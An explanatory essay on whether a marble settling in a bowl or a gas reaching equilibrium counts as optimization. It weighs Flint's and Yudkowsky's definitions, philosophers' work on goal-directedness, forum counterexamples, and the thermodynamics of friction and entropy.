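# Whether balls settling in bowls and gases reaching equilibrium count as optimization

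## What it means to define optimization by convergence

Some definitions of optimization count any system that moves reliably from many starting states to a few end states and gets back on course when something disturbs it. A marble in a bowl and a gas in a box seem to fit these definitions, though many people would deny that either optimizes anything. Wherever the marble is released on the side of the bowl, it rolls back and forth until it rests at the lowest point, and a nudge on the way only delays it. A gas let into an empty box spreads until it fills the box evenly, and if a piston briefly crowds it into one end, it spreads out again.

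Optimization has narrower technical meanings. In computer science, an optimization algorithm takes an objective function, which gives every candidate solution a number, and looks for the candidate with the lowest or highest number. Engineers speak of optimizing a factory when they raise its output for a given cost. In *The ground of optimization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Alex Flint (2020) asked what such cases have in common as physical processes. The question matters to people who study AI risk because they expect the danger of a powerful system to come from how strongly it can optimize its surroundings. *Defining optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, reports that no formal definition has won acceptance and that people mostly feel they know optimization when they see it.

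### A program that recovers from interference

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate, x, of 1. Its objective function, (x² − 2)², is zero when x² equals 2 and positive otherwise. At each step the program calculates the function's slope at x, which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times that slope from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004. The loop runs until the slope is almost zero, by which time x is very close to 1.41421356. Programmers call this method gradient descent because each step goes downhill on the function.

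If someone interrupts the square-root program halfway and overwrites x with 5, the program computes the slope at 5, which is 460, moves to 4.54, and works its way down to the same answer as before. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint's comparison is a web server that loses a central variable while handling a request.

The *state space* is the set of all states a system could be in, under a chosen description. In this example, if the description is just the value of x, the state space is all the numbers the computer can store. The *target set* is the set of states the system tends to end up in, which here contains only the square root of two. The word "target" doesn't imply intention. The *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target set. A *perturbation* is a disturbance that changes the state while the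 system is running, such as overwriting x.

Flint describes the basin as every number the machine can represent, but the basin of the program he wrote is smaller. Overwriting x with −1 makes the program settle at minus the square root of two, where the function is also zero. Overwriting x with 0, where the slope is zero, makes it stop at once with the wrong answer. If x is above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the one before, and the estimate diverges towards infinity. These exceptions don't undermine his general point, since he holds that every basin has an edge and that a system pushed past it goes somewhere else.

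### Flint's definition and the ball in the valley

Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends towards a small target set from any state in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps tending towards that set despite perturbations. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. Flint also excludes billiard balls in motion, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

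A reviewer of the essay objected that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that is disturbed but stays inside its basin will converge from its new state as it would from any other starting point there. The objection is logically correct, but the clause draws attention to which disturbances a system can recover from and how large they can be. The other two clauses leave this vague, and Flint makes it his main test for telling optimization from other processes.

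His definition applies to whole systems. In the program example, the system is the physical computer running the code, not x, because x by itself is an inert number that something else changes. He treats building a house the same way. If a sealed chamber contains builders, food, materials and a blueprint, its contents tend towards a state with a finished house in it. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

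Flint's definition doesn't require a system to have one part that acts and another that is acted on. The example with the builders can be divided this way, but Flint points out that other cases don't divide so neatly. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size, but no part of the tree makes the rest grow. Even its DNA doesn't qualify, because every cell carries a copy and the DNA can do nothing without the cell's machinery. Flint compares looking for the responsible part to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The definition therefore doesn't exclude the marble just because nothing in the bowl is trying to get it to the bottom.

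Flint counts a ball rolling in a small valley as optimization. The system is the valley and the ball. The basin is all the places in the valley where the ball might start, and the target set is the lowest point, or points if there are several. Strictly, the description needs the ball's velocity as well as its position, since a ball that crosses the lowest point at speed will climb the far side and has not yet settled. If something moves the ball while it is rolling, or speeds it up (within the limits of the valley), it still ends at the bottom. But if the ball became a cube it would no longer roll down, and Flint says the system has no robustness along many more such dimensions. He therefore calls it a weak case of optimization, weaker than a valley that also contains a robot whose job is to get the ball down.

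Defining optimization by convergence predictably includes a ball settling in a bowl. Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to the attractor, a concept from the mathematics of changing systems. MathWorld's *Attractor* defines it as a set of states that neighbouring states approach over time, and a ball coming to rest in a bowl is about the simplest example.

### Yudkowsky's measure of improbability

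An older proposal on the same forum looks at the result and how unlikely it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI who founded LessWrong, gave the recipe in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it some weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by some preference. Count the ones that are at least as good as the outcome that actually came about, and divide by the total. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target that the process hit:

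optimization power in bits = −log₂(fraction of states at least as good as the outcome)

Alex Altair, in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), illustrates the measure with three coin flips and a preference for heads. Only one of the eight equally likely results is as good as three heads, so three heads scores −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. Four of the eight have at least two heads, so a result with exactly two heads scores 1 bit. Three tails scores 0 bits because every result is at least as good. An outcome that random trials would match once in a million tries scores 19.9 bits.

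Yudkowsky's definition requires a ranking of outcomes and a way to measure how much of the state space each group of outcomes takes up. Flint's doesn't require preferences or a mind, but applying it means knowing what the system would have done from other starting points and under other disturbances. A single lucky throw of three heads scores 3 bits under Yudkowsky's formula, though nothing steered the coins. He treats a high score as evidence of an optimization process, and one lucky throw is weak evidence.

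The formula alone does not exclude the marble. If we divide the bowl into 1,024 patches of equal area and rank lower patches above higher ones, a marble in the lowest patch scores 10 bits. Yudkowsky objects to such cases because of a separate condition, that describing something as optimization must let us predict something that a plainer description does not. He writes that if a coin always lands heads, there is no need to say that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" covers the facts.

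Yudkowsky applied the condition to a rolling ball in LessWrong's reference entry *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026. Someone playing against a strong chess engine can predict that it will win much more easily than they can predict its next move, and its moves are best explained by the win they lead to. Predicting where a ball on a rugged mountain will stop, by contrast, means following the local slope and the ball's momentum until it drops into a pit and gets stuck. Assuming that the ball picks the quickest route to the foot of the mountain would give the wrong answer. Yudkowsky concludes that the chess engine is more of an optimizer than the ball.

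This argument works better for a rugged mountain than for a smooth bowl. An observer can reliably predict that a marble in a bowl will end up at the lowest point, and can do so far more easily than predicting every swing. The same pattern was supposed to distinguish the chess engine. Yudkowsky could answer as he does about the coin, that a marble that keeps losing energy must end up at the bottom, which explains the outcome without assuming that the marble wants anything. This reply seems fair, but it makes the difference between marble and engine depend partly on what an observer can predict. He accepts this, and in 2008 called the condition an epistemic criterion more than a physical one.

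### Microstates, entropy and dissipation

Whether the marble and the gas converge depends on how one describes them, and physics has standard terms for two levels of description. A *microstate* is a complete specification of every particle in a system. For a gas of n molecules, this takes 6n numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, 2023). A *macrostate* is a coarse description, such as density and temperature, that many microstates share. Swapping two molecules of the same kind changes the microstate but not the density or temperature. *Entropy* is the logarithm of the number, or volume, of microstates compatible with a macrostate. A gas spread evenly through a box has a higher entropy than the same gas at the same temperature confined to the left half, because its molecules can be in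 more places.

*Dissipation* is the spreading of ordered energy, such as motion, into heat. As the marble rolls, friction turns its motion into the disordered jostling of molecules in the glass, the bowl and the air. Without friction, the marble would roll back and forth forever, so MathWorld restricts attractors to systems that dissipate. A description of the marble's position and velocity leaves out the motion of those molecules.

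Yudkowsky's measure is a kind of entropy defined relative to a ranking of outcomes, and it can improve while physical entropy grows. His example in *Measuring Optimization Power* is a switch in an unknown position. Forcing it into the right position requires getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat radiated into space. The world has then become more orderly according to the ranking of someone who cares about the switch and not the photon.

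### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle about the marble and the gas comes from three claims, each of them plausible alone:

1. Robust convergence from many states to a small set of states is enough for optimization.
2. The marble and the gas converge in this way.
3. Neither the marble nor the gas optimizes.

The first two together imply that both optimize, which the third denies. Every position in the debate gives up at least one of them.

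Some writers give up the third. *Defining optimization* concedes that very simple attractors are not good examples of what people find impressive about optimization, but counts them anyway. Altair says in a comment on the draft that optimization is weaker than agency and includes balls rolling into basins. On this view, the interesting distinction is between agents and everything else that optimizes. Dovetail's *Optimization* says that an agent tries to bring about a change, and a ball rolling into a valley does not. People who say that the marble optimizes only slightly also give up the third, since they still count it as optimizing.

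Giving up the second claim means saying that the system only appears to converge because the description leaves part of it out. Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, explains why a physicist might say this. The basic laws of motion are reversible, so two different microstates of an isolated system never become the same one. Part of the system can settle into a narrow range of states only if the differences among its starting states survive somewhere else, for instance in waste heat. A further reason to doubt that the gas converges is that, counted by microstates, it moves into a larger region rather than a smaller one.

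Those who reject the first claim accept that the marble and the gas converge, but they require something more for optimization, such as a special mechanism, a search among alternatives, the ability to learn, or a benefit to someone. Yudkowsky's 2026 entry takes this position, describing an optimization process as one that searches for actions and plans which it predicts will hit an otherwise improbable target. This description excludes the marble, which has no means of searching. Yudkowsky does count natural selection as an optimization process, with an implicit preference for better replicators.

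The marble and the gas may get different answers, but anyone who defends the third claim has to address both. Showing that a gas does not converge on a small set of states doesn't settle the marble's case, because the marble still optimizes if convergence suffices. Flint, for example, denies that the universe is heading for a small set of states as it runs down to equilibrium, but he accepts that the ball optimizes.

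## The objection that the definition admits too much

Several readers of Flint's essay thought the ball in the valley exposed a fault in his definition. They argued that if a ball optimizes because it comes to rest at the lowest point, so does nearly everything else that settles into a steady condition, and a definition this broad doesn't identify what is special about optimization. A defender has to show either that the definition excludes more than these critics think or that its breadth does no harm.

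### The equilibrium problem

Philosophers had the same argument about goal-directed behaviour decades before Flint wrote. Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) describes attempts to explain what makes a woodpecker hunting for grubs goal-directed without referring to minds or future causes. These attempts drew on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and relied on two signs in a system's behaviour. The behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach its goal state by different routes or from different starting positions, and *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to keep it from that state.

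One of their standard examples was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, which brings the water content back to that level.

Plasticity is close to having a basin of attraction, and persistence is close to recovering from perturbations, so this account and Flint's include many of the same systems. Bedau's counterexamples to this account are a marble in a bowl and a damped pendulum, one that friction and air resistance bring to rest. He calls the difficulty of excluding them the *equilibrium problem*. The problem is hard because the blood's water balance, which nobody wants to exclude, also returns to an equilibrium.

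Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who defended the approach, conceded in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977) that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would qualify as goal-directed. The concept of goal-directedness "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous". Nagel kept the approach but added a condition about the independence of the variables that govern a system.

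Bedau has two reasons for not simply accepting the marble as goal-directed. The first is that it offends common sense, and the second concerns systems that malfunction. Suppose a faulty heating system set to 20 degrees holds a room at 30. If someone opens a window, the room cools and then returns to 30. By the tests of plasticity and persistence, the system's goal is 30 degrees and it is working perfectly, despite the fault.

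The argument from malfunction is stronger against a theory of goals than against Flint's definition. Flint can say that the heating system's target set is 30 degrees and that it fails by the owner's separate standard. The appeal to common sense is also weaker against his definition. It sounds odd to say that a marble has a goal, but physicists routinely say that a soap film minimizes its area without implying that it has a purpose.

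### Leaves, knives and a departing spaceship

The LessWrong contributor Chantiel posted a long series of counterexamples in the comments on Flint's essay. The first ones included a decomposing leaf and a person growing old and wrinkled. Flint replied that these are cases of increasing entropy. Most arrangements of a leaf's matter are decomposed ones, so the supposed target set is almost as big as the whole state space, but the definition requires it to be small.

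Chantiel answered with three cases meant to avoid this reply, asking whether a leaf that dries in the sun and turns from green to yellow is optimizing for yellowness, whether a knife that someone uses but never sharpens is optimizing for bluntness, and whether a spaceship leaving Earth is optimizing for distance.

Flint's reply applies to the knife. An edge can be blunt in far more ways than it can be sharp, so "blunt" isn't a small target. The reply applies to the leaf for a similar reason, because its green pigment is a delicate molecule and the same atoms can be arranged in many more ways without it. But in both cases the reply depends on counting arrangements of matter. If we describe the leaf only by its colour on a scale from green to yellow, yellow is a small part of the scale, and a leaf touched up with fresh pigment will fade again.

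The spaceship is a poor counterexample for a different reason. It never settles anywhere, and "far from Earth" covers nearly all of space. If something reverses its direction while it is coasting, it heads back towards Earth. A ship with a navigation system would correct its course, but it is much more reasonable to call that ship an optimizer.

Chantiel gave more cases in a later post, *A new definition of optimizer*. Bread left in a toaster ends up toasted or burnt, no matter how someone moves it around inside. A rocket set to burn all its fuel ends up with none. Two chemicals react until the container holds only their product. An animal in a place without food ends up with almost no body fat, whatever it weighed at the start.

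The chemical reaction is probably the best of these. If we describe it only by the amounts of A, B and C, it moves from a wide range of mixtures to a single one. If someone replaces some of the C with fresh A and B, these react too. Flint's point about entropy doesn't apply to this description, though it might if the description also covered the heat that the reaction gives off. The definition therefore applies to the reaction as much as it does to the marble.

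The starving animal is another example of the wrong goal problem. It is searching for food, but the definition makes it part of a system that optimizes for thinness. Flint could reply that the optimizing system is the animal together with the barren land, and that he isn't describing what the animal wants. This is consistent, but it means a system's target set can be the opposite of what its only agent is trying to achieve.

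### Choosing the target

Flint's essay excludes moving billiard balls from its definition of optimization. Chantiel asked why the target couldn't be any state where all the balls are stationary. Flint agreed that the table qualifies in that sense, just as a ball rolling down a hill does.

Flint could hardly exclude the billiard table because moving a ball changes the final arrangement, since the same reasoning would exclude the tree. A tree that loses a branch may end up with its branches arranged differently, but Flint counts all full-sized trees as members of one target set. Moving a billiard ball likewise changes the final arrangement, but every ball still stops.

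The table still converges less completely than the marble. Ignoring spin, describing 16 balls on a table takes 64 numbers, two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. Coming to rest sets the 32 velocity numbers to zero but leaves the 32 for position free. Describing a marble in a bowl takes four numbers, and coming to rest at the lowest point fixes all of them. If the description leaves out velocity, the table doesn't converge at all, because the balls can stop almost anywhere.

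Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Flint whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy makes the galaxy a system that optimizes for a big black hole. He credited the example to his colleague Ramana Kumar. Flint accepts that it does, but he may have conceded too much. A star that isn't losing energy can orbit a black hole indefinitely, and the Sun has circled the one at the centre of the Milky Way for billions of years without spiralling in. Most of a galaxy's stars are therefore more like Flint's satellite, which he excludes, than like his ball. Gas close to the black hole does fall in, because it loses energy through friction, so Kumar's question is a fair one about the gas.

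Whether a satellite counts as an optimizing system depends on the target. A reader from an applied physics laboratory pointed out that Flint had taken a particular orbit as the target. If the target is instead wreckage on the ground, a satellite in low orbit is like a ball in a valley, because the thin upper atmosphere will slow it until it falls, unless a push sends it out of orbit altogether.

In each of these cases, someone watched where a system went and then called that the target. The obvious remedy is to restrict which sets of states can be targets. Many textbooks require that an attractor can't be divided into smaller ones, and targets could be restricted in the same way. This rule excludes the billiard table, because a ball at rest on flat cloth stays wherever someone puts it, so no single arrangement attracts the arrangements near it, and only the set of all of them does. But the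 rule might also exclude the tree, which doesn't regrow its old arrangement of branches. It doesn't exclude the marble, because the lowest point of the bowl can't be divided.

Another restriction would be to admit only targets that somebody cares about. Bedau considers this idea for goal-directed systems and rejects it for three reasons. It would make the existence of goal-directed systems depend on the existence of humans. It would deny goals to organisms that nobody has discovered. And it would count the marble and bowl as goal-directed whenever someone took an interest in the marble, though wanting a marble to return to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the bowl and marble a goal. The third reason matters most here, because it means the restriction doesn't reliably exclude the case that prompted it.

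### Choosing the system

The satellite example also shows that whoever applies the definition can choose what belongs to the system and what counts as a perturbation. Many satellites carry thrusters that push them back when they drift. If the target is the intended orbit, the thrusters are part of the optimizing system and air resistance is a perturbation. If the target is wreckage on the ground, these roles are reversed, even though the satellite moves in the same way.

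The reader who raised the satellite case made a similar point about billiards. On a table without friction, where collisions lose no energy, the balls would keep bouncing until each one fell into a pocket, apart from a few that might get into a repeating pattern. That table tends towards having every ball in a pocket. We can think of a real table as the same system disturbed by friction, and say that it tends towards the same result even though the balls usually stop first.

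This goes too far, because the system doesn't withstand a disturbance that almost always stops the balls short. The satellite is the stronger example because it reaches the ground in one case and stays in orbit in the other, at least until the thrusters run out of fuel. Its classification depends on whether the thrusters are working, which is a physical fact. Much of the apparent freedom disappears once we specify which parts are present and how they behave.

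Flint excludes satellites from his definition, but later in the essay he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop that a system settles into and then repeats. The exclusion was right, because a satellite without air resistance or thrusters stays in whatever orbit it is in and isn't drawn toward a particular one.

The same reader also questioned how Flint chooses the basin. Flint says that a capped bottle of water doesn't optimize for keeping the water in, because the basin and the target set are the same: in both, all the water molecules are inside. But if the cap let molecules in and not out, any molecules loose in the room would eventually hit the cap and end up in the bottle, so with a wider basin the bottle would qualify. Such a cap would need a source of power to avoid breaking the second law of thermodynamics, but this doesn't affect the argument. Once we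 have fixed a target set, the basin should be every state from which the system in fact reaches it, not something we also choose. An ordinary capped bottle then doesn't qualify, because molecules outside have no tendency to go in.

The choice of state space is a harder problem. Another commenter imagined adding dummy variables to the description of a system, which the system resets to zero at every step. Adding more of them makes the basin as large as one likes while the target set stays the same size. A computer program that only sets a variable to zero would also meet the definition, since it recovers from every change to that variable. Flint's definition does not exclude useless variables, and excluding them takes some judgement about which description of a system is natural.

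### Rankings instead of target sets

*Order-theoretic optimization*, another of Dovetail's reference pages, replaces target sets with an ordering that determines which of any two states ranks higher. A system optimizes if it moves up the ordering over time. Ngo had made a similar suggestion to Flint in 2020. He noticed that Flint hadn't said what it means to evolve *towards* a target set. Either the system must reach the set, or we need a way to tell whether it is getting closer. Ngo saw little point in sharply separating target states from the rest if we are already ranking states by closeness. He proposed ranking all states with a utility function, which gives each one a number, and keeping Flint's requirement about perturbations.

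Ngo's example was someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed they reach, they try to go faster, so no set of states is the target. Flint's essay has a similar case, a person working to make money. He says a bank balance has no upper limit, so the system follows a continuous gradient and doesn't settle at a fixed point. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which has no further goal once anything disturbs the pieces. Flint's definition excludes this AI because its target set is no smaller than its basin, although a very capable AI of this kind might do a great deal to protect the board.

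For systems that do settle down, the two approaches nearly coincide. The marble's height isn't a suitable ranking, because the marble rises each time it climbs the far side of the bowl. Its total mechanical energy is:

E = mgh + ½mv²

Here m is the marble's mass, g the strength of gravity, h its height above the lowest point and v its speed (the formula leaves out the energy of its spin). Friction makes E fall until the marble is at rest, when E is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *Lyapunov function*, and have proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every stable attractor has one. A system that converges on a target set therefore usually moves up some ranking as well. A definition based on rankings also covers cases such as Ngo's traveller, but it again admits Chantiel's spaceship, which moves up a ranking by distance as long as nothing turns it round.

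Flint worries that every behaviour will fit some ranking. If a system passes through states A, B, C and D, we can rank each state above the one before it, and the system then counts as having optimized. Alex Altair, who wrote the *draft introduction to optimization*, admits that its framework has this problem. Adding perturbations doesn't remove it. In a system without randomness, each state has exactly one successor, so we can rank every state below its successor, whichever path a perturbation puts the system on.

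The worry is slightly overstated, because it is impossible to invent a ranking that always goes up for a system that returns to an earlier state. A frictionless pendulum passes through the same positions and speeds on every swing, so such a ranking would have to place a state above itself. *Defining optimization* similarly says that optimization in some sense isn't possible in ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread out around the whole state space. Even so, an invented ranking can fit a great many systems that nobody would call optimizers.

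Altair's *Draft inferring minimizers* looks for a remedy in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. A ranking that merely lists the states in the order the system visited them takes about as long to write down as a record of the whole path. A ranking much shorter than that record is informative about the system. This seems a sensible way to exclude invented rankings, but it supports counting the marble as an optimizer, because "less energy is better" is about as short as a ranking can be. A ranking by entropy is also short, and *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* points out that if higher entropy ranks higher, two gases mixing in a container optimize, although no part of the container is responsible.

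Short rankings are also easy to find in mechanics. A thrown stone follows a path for which a quantity called the action is stationary, meaning that tiny changes to the path barely change the action. In simple cases, the path has the least action of all. The philosopher Patrick Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel used principles of this kind to argue that teleology isn't special to biology, since they allow physicists to state classical mechanics in the language of goals. These principles rank whole paths rather than single states, so they don't satisfy Dovetail's definition. But if we allowed rankings of paths, even the frictionless pendulum would have a short one.

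### The case for accepting the ball

Flint is willing to let his definition include the ball. He told Chantiel that the whole point of the essay was to get past the idea that optimization needs an agent optimizing something else, because that idea makes people see agents everywhere. He wants a class of systems wider than agents that includes trees.

*Order-theoretic optimization* also says that a ball rolling down a hill is optimizing, but that this doesn't mean the ball feels good about it. On this view, a theory of optimization has to leave out preferences before it can explain what systems with preferences add. The page argues that a general definition makes theorems more useful, since a theorem with fewer assumptions is more likely to hold for real systems. Altair expects research on agents to go better if people first agree on a framework for optimization in general. These are largely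 Altair's own views. *About this wiki* explains that Altair wrote all of Dovetail's pages at first and that others working there will have their own beliefs.

The definition counts a marble settling in a bowl as an optimizing system, so any theorem true of every optimizing system is also true of the marble. Such a theorem can't explain why a chess engine is harder to obstruct than a marble, or why some optimizing systems might be dangerous. Dovetail accepts that not all optimization is dangerous, and uses the narrower concept of an agent to pick out the systems that seem most dangerous.

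Physicists find the concept of an attractor useful even though it is just as broad. Marbles, pendulums, electrical circuits and animal populations can all have attractors. The concept still excludes many systems, such as frictionless pendulums and planets in their orbits. It also lets researchers ask how large the basin is, how quickly the system returns, and whether it settles at a point, in a loop or in something more complicated. An engineer who asks whether a power grid will recover after a fault is asking about an attractor, and the answer is useful even though marbles have attractors too.

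Attractors are useful partly because physicists can't choose them freely. They first pick variables whose present values are enough to predict their future values, and the equations of motion then determine which attractors exist. A leaf's colour fails this test, because how soon the leaf turns yellow also depends on water, sunlight and pigment. If Flint's definition required variables that pass the test, it would exclude many of Chantiel's examples, or at least the crude descriptions that make them look absurd. It would still include the marble, whose position and velocity predict its motion very well. Answering the objection that the definition applies to almost anything would therefore not answer the objection that it applies to the marble.

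Whether including the marble is a fault depends on what the definition is for. Nagel needed a concept that would separate goal-directed processes from other physical ones, so a definition this broad would not have worked for him. Chantiel wants a definition that helps detect *mesa-optimization*, where training an AI model produces a model that itself runs an optimization process. A tool that searched code for this would be useless if it flagged everything as ordinary as a toaster. The objection succeeds for that purpose, and Altair's hope for a general theory gives the tool's designer no reason to use the broad definition.

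In *A new definition of optimizer*, Chantiel proposes a narrower definition but ends by doubting that the word matters much. Chantiel imagines an alien drone that conquers worlds by reflex alone. The drone wouldn't count as an optimizer under this definition, but it would be just as dangerous as one.

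## Friction, heat and exclusions based on dissipation

One natural way to exclude the marble is to keep Flint's definition and add a rule against systems that converge by giving off heat. Whether such a rule can work depends on how friction makes the marble converge and what happens to the differences among its starting states.

### Why the ball settles

Suppose a ball moves back and forth along one line through the lowest point of a smooth bowl. Close to that point, the bowl pushes it back with a force proportional to its distance x from the middle. If friction slows it with a force proportional to its speed, Newton's second law gives:

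m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0

Here m is the ball's mass, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The constant k measures how strongly the bowl pushes the ball back, and c measures the strength of the friction.

Each state of the ball is a point in a plane, with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical one. If we know only roughly where the ball starts and how fast it is moving, its possible states fill a small patch of this plane. Over a short time Δt, the patch changes in three ways:

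- Each point moves sideways by its velocity times Δt. Points with higher velocities move further, so the patch slants like a deck of cards that someone has pushed askew. Its area stays the same.
- The bowl's push changes each velocity by −(k/m)·x·Δt. This slants the patch along the other axis, again without changing its area.
- Friction multiplies every velocity by 1 − (c/m)·Δt. This flattens the patch and reduces its area by the same factor.

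Only friction affects the area. Over many short intervals its effect adds up to:

area after time t = starting area × e^(−ct/m)

If friction halves the width of the ball's swings every second, it also halves the ball's top speed, so the area covered by its possible positions and velocities falls to a quarter each second. After ten seconds, less than a millionth of the area remains. The ball converges in the sense that a wide range of positions and velocities shrinks towards a single point.

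Without friction, c is zero and the area never changes. The ball keeps swinging with the same width forever, and the patch of possible states circles the resting point without closing in on it. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, uses a pendulum to show that frictionless systems conserve areas like these, while dissipative systems shrink them.

The equation simplifies the motion of a real marble in two ways. Rolling friction on glass hardly depends on speed, so a real marble stops after a finite time, sometimes slightly off the lowest point, while the ball in the equation keeps getting closer to that point but never comes to rest. The equation also leaves out random collisions with molecules. The molecules that slow the marble also keep it trembling very slightly, so its range of states can't shrink to a point.

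### Where the lost differences go

The shrinking patch seems to conflict with *Liouville's theorem*, a basic result of mechanics. The theorem applies to any system whose motion follows from an energy function H by Hamilton's equations, q′ = ∂H/∂p and p′ = −∂H/∂q, where q is a position and p the matching momentum. The system's *phase space* is the state space whose coordinates are the positions and momenta of all its particles. As the states in any region of phase space move, the region may change shape but keeps its volume.

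The proof is that the region stretches along q at the rate ∂²H/∂q∂p and along p at the rate −∂²H/∂p∂q, and these cancel for every pair of coordinates. The textbook section *Liouville's Theorem* compares the possible states to an incompressible fluid and notes that the theorem holds even when H changes over time. Someone who rocks a frictionless bowl on a fixed schedule can therefore move the marble but can't concentrate its possible states, because the schedule doesn't depend on where the marble is.

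Friction appears to reduce phase-space volume only because the equation for the ball leaves out most of the particles involved. Drag is the combined effect of a huge number of collisions with molecules, and each collision conserves phase-space volume, so the ball, the bowl and the air together lose none. The Theoretical Minimum (2007), a series of physics lectures, describes friction as a case of ignored degrees of freedom, which is why several paths can appear to end in the same state.

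Two marbles released 3 cm and 5 cm up the side of a glass bowl both come to rest at the bottom, but the second leaves more heat in the glass and the air. Two marbles released from the same height on opposite sides leave the same amount of heat but different molecular motions. If the velocity of every molecule were reversed, each marble would climb back to where it began.

A 10-gram marble that settles 5 cm below its starting point converts 0.01 × 9.81 × 0.05 joules, or about 5 millijoules, of potential energy into heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this heat adds 0.0049/300, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ joules per kelvin, to the entropy of the surroundings. One bit of entropy is k_B ln 2, or 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so the surroundings gain about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ bits.

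The marble's position and velocity lose far fewer bits than the surroundings gain. If the bowl is 20 cm across and 5 cm deep, the marble can start up to 10 cm from the middle in either horizontal direction, with a speed of up to about 1 metre per second. Once it has settled, collisions with molecules move it by about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom, at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second. The ranges of its two position coordinates and two velocity components have each narrowed by a factor of about 1.5 billion, or 30 bits, for a total of about 120 bits. The surroundings gain more than 10¹⁶ bits for each bit the marble loses.

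Very little of this heat is necessary. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) state the generalized Landauer principle, under which a process that lowers a system's entropy by n bits at temperature T must release at least n·k_B·T·ln 2 of heat. For 120 bits at room temperature, the minimum is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The marble releases much more because it had to lose the potential energy from its starting height.

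### A mushroom in a sealed chamber

In *All of clwainwright's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong commenter clwainwright uses the same physics to object that no closed physical system satisfies Flint's definition, because entropy increases and so the system's target set is never smaller than its basin.

Liouville's theorem makes this objection more exact than the second law of thermodynamics does. Let B be a basin and T a target set, both made up of microstates of a closed system. If every state in B ends up in T, then after some time the states that began in B occupy a region inside T with the same volume as B. T is therefore at least as large as B, but Flint requires it to be smaller.

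The objection applies to Flint's wording, because the opening summary of *The ground of optimization* describes an optimizing system as physically closed. A few paragraphs later, though, the essay refers to "some part of the universe" moving towards a small set. Part of a closed system, such as the marble, can do that.

clwainwright expected the reply that a growing tree isn't closed, since it takes in sunlight and gives off heat, and offered a case without sunlight. Soil, air and fungal spores sit in a sealed chamber, and a mushroom grows. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, a growing mushroom surely is one too. But a fungus lives by breaking down plant matter, mostly into carbon dioxide and water, and this gives off heat. clwainwright concludes that the atoms can form a grown mushroom in vastly more ways than they can form soil with the nutrients still in it. A different state space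 might fit the intuition that mushrooms are special, but clwainwright saw no rigorous way to choose one.

The comparison is right for the whole chamber, whose final state includes the extra gas and warmth, but the atoms of the mushroom alone are different. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that, for each arrangement of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms that makes a living cell, there are about 2^46,000,000 arrangements in all. If anything similar holds for a mushroom, its living arrangements are a tiny target among all the possible ones. Like the marble, the mushroom then converges when described on its own, while the rest of the chamber takes up the entropy. Deciding which part to describe still takes judgement, but Flint's definition already had that problem.

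Flint had discussed entropy in the essay. He grants that if we sealed any of his examples in a chamber and waited, its power would run out, its materials would decay, and we would be left with a uniform gas. In that sense there are no optimizing systems at all. He doesn't find this very serious, because people describe how a thermostat controls a house without adding that both will decay in the end. He nevertheless suggests two possible refinements:

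- Assume an external power source, and ask what the system does given that source.
- Set a time limit, and require the system to tend towards its target only until then.

A time limit deals with decay and with Poincaré's recurrence theorem, by which an isolated mechanical system with limited space and energy will almost always return very close to its starting state eventually. But it doesn't answer clwainwright's objection, because the phase-space volume of a closed system doesn't shrink even briefly. A power source isn't enough either, because if it feeds energy into a chamber with perfectly insulating walls, the chamber only gets hotter.

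Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, agreed that closed systems don't optimize and amended the refinement. He said the power source has to supply low-entropy energy, and the system needs a sink for the entropy it gets rid of. If the basin is 2^X times as large as the target set, the system has to export at least X bits of entropy. Kwa thought it might be hard to define the source and the sink rigorously.

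This seems to be the right fix, and it makes the definition include the marble again, along with the mushroom and the tree. The glass and the air are the marble's entropy sink. The marble needs no outside power while it rolls, because whoever placed it on the slope supplied the energy. To exclude the marble, the definition needs a further condition.

### Excluding systems that raise total entropy

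Under the simplest such condition, a system doesn't optimize if its activity raises total entropy. Chantiel thought Flint had made an exception of this kind when he dismissed the decomposing leaf. In a comment about water evaporating from a bottle cap, Chantiel pointed out that humans and robots give off heat whenever they do mechanical work, so they also raise the entropy of their surroundings. An exception for every system that raises entropy would therefore exclude humans and robots too.

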